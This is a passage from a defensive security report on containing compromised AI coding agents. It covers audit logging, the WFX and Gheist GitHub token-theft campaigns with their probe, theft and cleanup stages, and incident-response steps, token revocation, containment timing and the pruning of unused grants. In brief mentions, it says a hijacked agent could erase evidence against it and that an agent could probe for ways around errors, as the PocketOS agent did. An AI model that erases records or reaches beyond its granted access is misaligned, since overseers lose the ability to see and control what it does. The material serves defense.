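| Credential | Token number 5531 | Shows what to revoke, and what else that token did |
| Request | Push a commit to `agent/waiting-list` | Shows what the agent tried to do |
| Decision | Allowed under policy version 57 | Shows which rules applied |
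| Result | Accepted as commit 8c1f | Shows what changed |

The log entry for the refused edit to article 318 omitted both the credential and the result. An entry should identify the token by its number and never include the token itself. It also needs separate fields for the decision and the result, because a permitted request can still fail and a request whose connection broke may have succeeded.

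If agents can edit these records, a hijacked agent can erase the evidence against it, and an agent trying to free up disk space can delete them by mistake. The programs that enforce the limits should therefore write the records. According to GitHub, the firewall in GitHub Agentic Workflows logs network destinations, a proxy logs requests to the model, and a gateway logs tool calls. The booking company should immediately copy such logs to a separate account that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. If the entries are numbered in sequence, a gap shows that at least one is missing.

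A campaign against GitHub users in autumn 2026 showed the value of separate copies. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes an attacker who used stolen tokens to add a workflow that printed a repository's secrets in the workflow's log. The attacker's tool downloaded the log and deleted the run seconds later. But GitHub's audit log still showed the runs and their deletion in the affected companies' private repositories. The companies' Amazon Web Services (AWS) records also showed their workflows signing in from the attacker's branches.

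### The WFX campaign

A larger campaign, known as WFX, began at about 12:45 UTC on November 10, 2026. The security company Aikido put the number of hijacked accounts at 4,837, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* explains that the attacker used valid tokens to open pull requests and push commits, as the tokens' owners might have done, and didn't exploit a flaw in GitHub. Nobody has established how the attacker got the tokens. GitHub had issued some of them to an app belonging to the hosting company Fly.io, but StepSecurity found no evidence of a breach there.

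From a repository owner's side, the attack had up to three stages:

1. **Probe.** A harmless pull request titled "docs: dependency audit notes" tested whether the token could write to the repository.
2. **Theft.** Where the token and the repository's settings allowed it, the attacker added a script of about 1,500 lines to something the build system would run. The script collected the secrets and cloud credentials that the job could reach and sent them to the attacker.
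3. **Cleanup.** The attacker reversed the change and deleted the run and its logs, usually within a minute.

*Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the only trace was often a skipped number in the list of runs. An owner who looked only at the current code would have found nothing wrong.

Reports of the campaign's size differ because they count different stages.

| What happened in the repository | Number | What the owner should assume |
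|---|---|---|
| The attacker opened a probe | 61,764 | The account that opened it is compromised |
| The attacker planted the script | At least 8,093 | The same, and any computer that installed packages from an affected version may be compromised too |
| A build job ran the script | At least 1,835 | The attacker has every secret and cloud role the workflows could reach |

StepSecurity estimates that the attacker pushed the script into thousands of repositories. Zorz writes that it was tens of thousands, but that figure fits only the probes. The 8,093 comes from another security company, SafeDep, which searched only the default branches of public repositories. Aikido's count of repositories where the script ran rose from 1,806 to 1,835, the figure reported in TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. Aikido also counted only public repositories, so the true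 totals are probably higher.

A planted script could do harm even if no build job ran it. In 771 of SafeDep's cases, the attacker made it an install script, which would also run on the computer of any developer who installed the project's packages.

Replacing the stolen secrets wasn't always enough, because the script also tried to use the access it found to create permanent AWS keys, open an AWS role to any AWS account, and add sign-in rules to applications on Microsoft's Azure cloud. An owner has to find and remove each of these separately.

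The attack could get around several common protections. Bailey (2026), in *wfx-loot*, notes that some of the stolen tokens belonged to bot accounts that could bypass branch protection. The booking company keeps such accounts off its bypass list. The script could also forge passing test results for repositories that require them before a merge. Blocking the attacker's known addresses stopped working on November 12, when new copies of the script began sending data through the messaging service Telegram. A list of permitted destinations would have blocked those copies too, as long as it didn't include Telegram.

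GitHub already had a defense against this kind of attack. Since July, it has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until somebody with write access approves them in a logged-in web session (GitHub, 2026). In the campaign that McCarthy and Ramati studied, the hold stopped every public run they checked. Yet WFX ran in at least 1,835 public repositories in November, so the hold evidently missed many of its runs. It also doesn't cover private repositories, such as the one that contains the booking company's code.

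None of these accounts attributes WFX to an AI agent. The case concerns build automation in general, which GitHub had identified in March as a target in its own right. It matters for agents because their tokens work the same way. A thief with the coding agent's token couldn't change the main branch or a workflow file, but could put the script in an ordinary test file on an `agent/` branch, where a test job would run it. Since the booking company's test jobs hold no secrets, the thief would gain little beyond the code, which the token could already read.

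### The order of response

Suppose the records show the coding agent's token in use from an unfamiliar address. The company should respond in this order:

1. **Stop new runs.** The issuer refuses new tasks and tokens for the coding agent, and an administrator blocks its account from starting workflows. Otherwise the agent could replace each token as fast as the company revokes it.
2. **Revoke its credentials at the issuer.** This means the service that created each credential, such as GitHub. The list comes from the records and includes any credential that the agent created or could read.
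3. **Confirm that the old credentials fail.** A program makes a harmless request with each one. Cline skipped this step and left the stolen token working for another week.
4. **Freeze releases.** The release program, the publishing job and the migration program stop accepting work, even from people.
5. **Check what other agents consumed.** The company lists everything the coding agent wrote since the first suspicious request, then everyone who used it.
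6. **Restore.** Administrators rebuild the application from the last commit they trust and recover any damaged data from backups.
7. **Reopen with narrower access.** The coding agent gets new credentials without the permission that caused the trouble, and it must pass its acceptance test before it gets any work.

If two people are available, one can freeze releases while the other revokes credentials. If only one person is available, they should revoke the credentials first, because the attacker may be using them on services that a freeze doesn't affect.

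Revoking access takes preparation. In February, GitHub (2026) gave large customers a way to block sign-ins for everyone except the enterprise's owners during an investigation. In June, GitHub (2026) added a single action that revokes all of one person's credentials. According to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026), an administrator can now also revoke one type of credential and leave the others working.

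But GitHub's documentation warns that these emergency actions affect users' credentials, not the one-hour tokens that a program gets through a GitHub App. Companies often give an agent its identity through such an app, so an administrator could revoke everything on the screen and still leave the agent with access. GitHub says that uninstalling the app deactivates all its tokens. If the six agents share one app, this stops them all, as with a shared service account.

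The fifth step is easy to underestimate. During WFX, automatic publishing carried the script into a PHP package and two versions of a Go module, although the attacker probably wasn't trying to publish anything. At the booking company, the review agent may have approved a bad change, the migration agent may have read a bad change, and the build system may have cached files from one. The company can use the graph of who can influence whom to decide where to look, and the records to see which of those routes the agent actually used.

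An incomplete cleanup leaves an opening for the next attacker. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) described an earlier campaign, GhostAction, in October. Zorz reports that in more than 100 repositories, the WFX attacker put the new script inside GhostAction's workflow files. Aikido thinks a different attacker ran GhostAction, so those owners had apparently left one attacker's files in place for another to use.

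### Why deleting an agent leaves its tokens working

Shutting down an agent's container after a failure stops the agent's next action, which may be enough for an honest mistake, but it doesn't revoke the agent's tokens. A service that receives a token checks whether the token is valid, not whether the program that requested it still exists. Deleting the container removes the copy stored there, but any copy in a log, in another agent's files or on an attacker's computer works until the token expires or its issuer revokes it.

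Any token the agent got in exchange for the first one also keeps working. Deleting the container can destroy evidence, such as the files the agent was working on. The company should cut off the container's network access, pause the container, and delete it after somebody has copied it.

### How long containment takes

The time from an agent's first harmful action until its access ends has three parts:

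$$T = d + c + r$$

Here $d$ is the detection delay, $c$ is the time the company takes to decide to act and stop the agent from getting new tokens, and $r$ is how long the agent's last token remains usable after that. With one-hour tokens that nobody can revoke, $r$ is 30 minutes on average and 60 at worst. If revocation works, $r$ is the time it takes.

| Situation | Detection | Decision | Remaining token life | Total |
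|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revocation, worst case | 40 min | 15 min | 60 min | 115 min |
| No revocation, average | 40 min | 15 min | 30 min | 85 min |
| Revocation works within 2 minutes | 40 min | 15 min | 2 min | 57 min |
| The person on duty can also act alone | 40 min | 3 min | 2 min | 45 min |
| An alert also goes out after 5 minutes | 5 min | 3 min | 2 min | 10 min |

Once revocation works, detection is the longest part of the delay in cutting off an agent. The decision is the easiest part to shorten, because the company only has to say in advance who may cut off an agent without asking. Stopping an agent by mistake usually means losing an hour or two of its work.

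Detection was very slow for many of WFX's targets. When StepSecurity searched GitHub on the morning of November 12, nearly 43 hours after the campaign began, about 90% of the probes were still open. Some were only minutes old, and an owner can notice a pull request without closing it, but Bailey reasonably takes this as a sign that most owners hadn't noticed. When detection takes 43 hours, a token lasting another 30 minutes makes little difference.

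The company has to calculate this time for every credential the attacker could have copied. If a build job exposed a permanent email key, revoking the coding agent's token in ten minutes leaves the email key working. WFX usually finished its work in a repository within about a minute, too fast for any realistic response to have prevented the theft. A fast response still limits what the thief can do afterward, and there is less to steal if secrets are kept out of test jobs.

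One way to detect a failure sooner is to leave a fake credential where an agent could find it but has no reason to use it. Any attempt to use it triggers an alert, whether the agent has been hijacked or is only looking for a way around an error, as the PocketOS agent was.

### Removing grants that nobody uses

Permissions tend to accumulate because agents report the ones they lack but not the ones they don't need. Every three months, the company should compare its table of grants with its records and remove any grant an agent hasn't used in that time, unless somebody can give a reason to keep it.

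Suppose the first review finds two unused grants among the 19. The deployment agent never read the package registry because the release program downloads each build itself. The company removes that grant. The migration agent never destroyed anything in staging, but it will need to when it tests the removal of the old `guests` column. The company therefore removes the permission from the agent's everyday role and lets the issuer provide it for that kind of task.

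An agent may use a grant regularly without needing it. For example, it may read a database every day when a short summary would be enough. The reviewer should therefore also look at a few tasks that used each powerful grant.

The review should cover everything else that gives access, including bypass lists, saved approvals, temporary increases in spending caps and outside apps. The Fly.io app could write to code, workflows and pull requests on behalf of users who had connected their accounts. If a developer tried such an app once and forgot about it, somebody else's system could still hold a working token for their account.

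### What wrongful refusals cost

Tighter limits also block some legitimate work. If the booking company's agents make 1,200 tool calls a day and the checks wrongly refuse 1% of them, someone has to deal with 12 refused calls a day, which takes two hours at ten minutes each. Reducing the rate of wrong refusals to 0.1% would cut that to about 12 minutes a day.

Some refusals do much more harm than wasting staff time. If the release program wrongly refuses a rollback while a faulty build is failing 200 requests a minute, a ten-minute delay causes 2,000 more failures. The company should therefore test that necessary actions succeed as thoroughly as it tests that forbidden ones are blocked, and it should practice its rollback under the same rules that will apply in an emergency.

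The company can estimate its error rate by having a person review a sample of refused calls each week and mark the ones the task needed. Counting only complaints from agents or employees would miss cases where an agent gave up or found another way. The company should sort the results by rule so that, if one rule causes most of the wrongful refusals, it can correct that rule and leave the others alone.

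A rule that hasn't blocked anything for a year may still be worth keeping. The ban on dropping production tables, for example, doesn't interfere with any work while nobody tries to drop one. A rule that blocks legitimate work every day needs to be corrected quickly, because otherwise somebody under pressure may switch off the whole check, as the developers did with their approval prompts in Salomon, Shaked and Noga's example.
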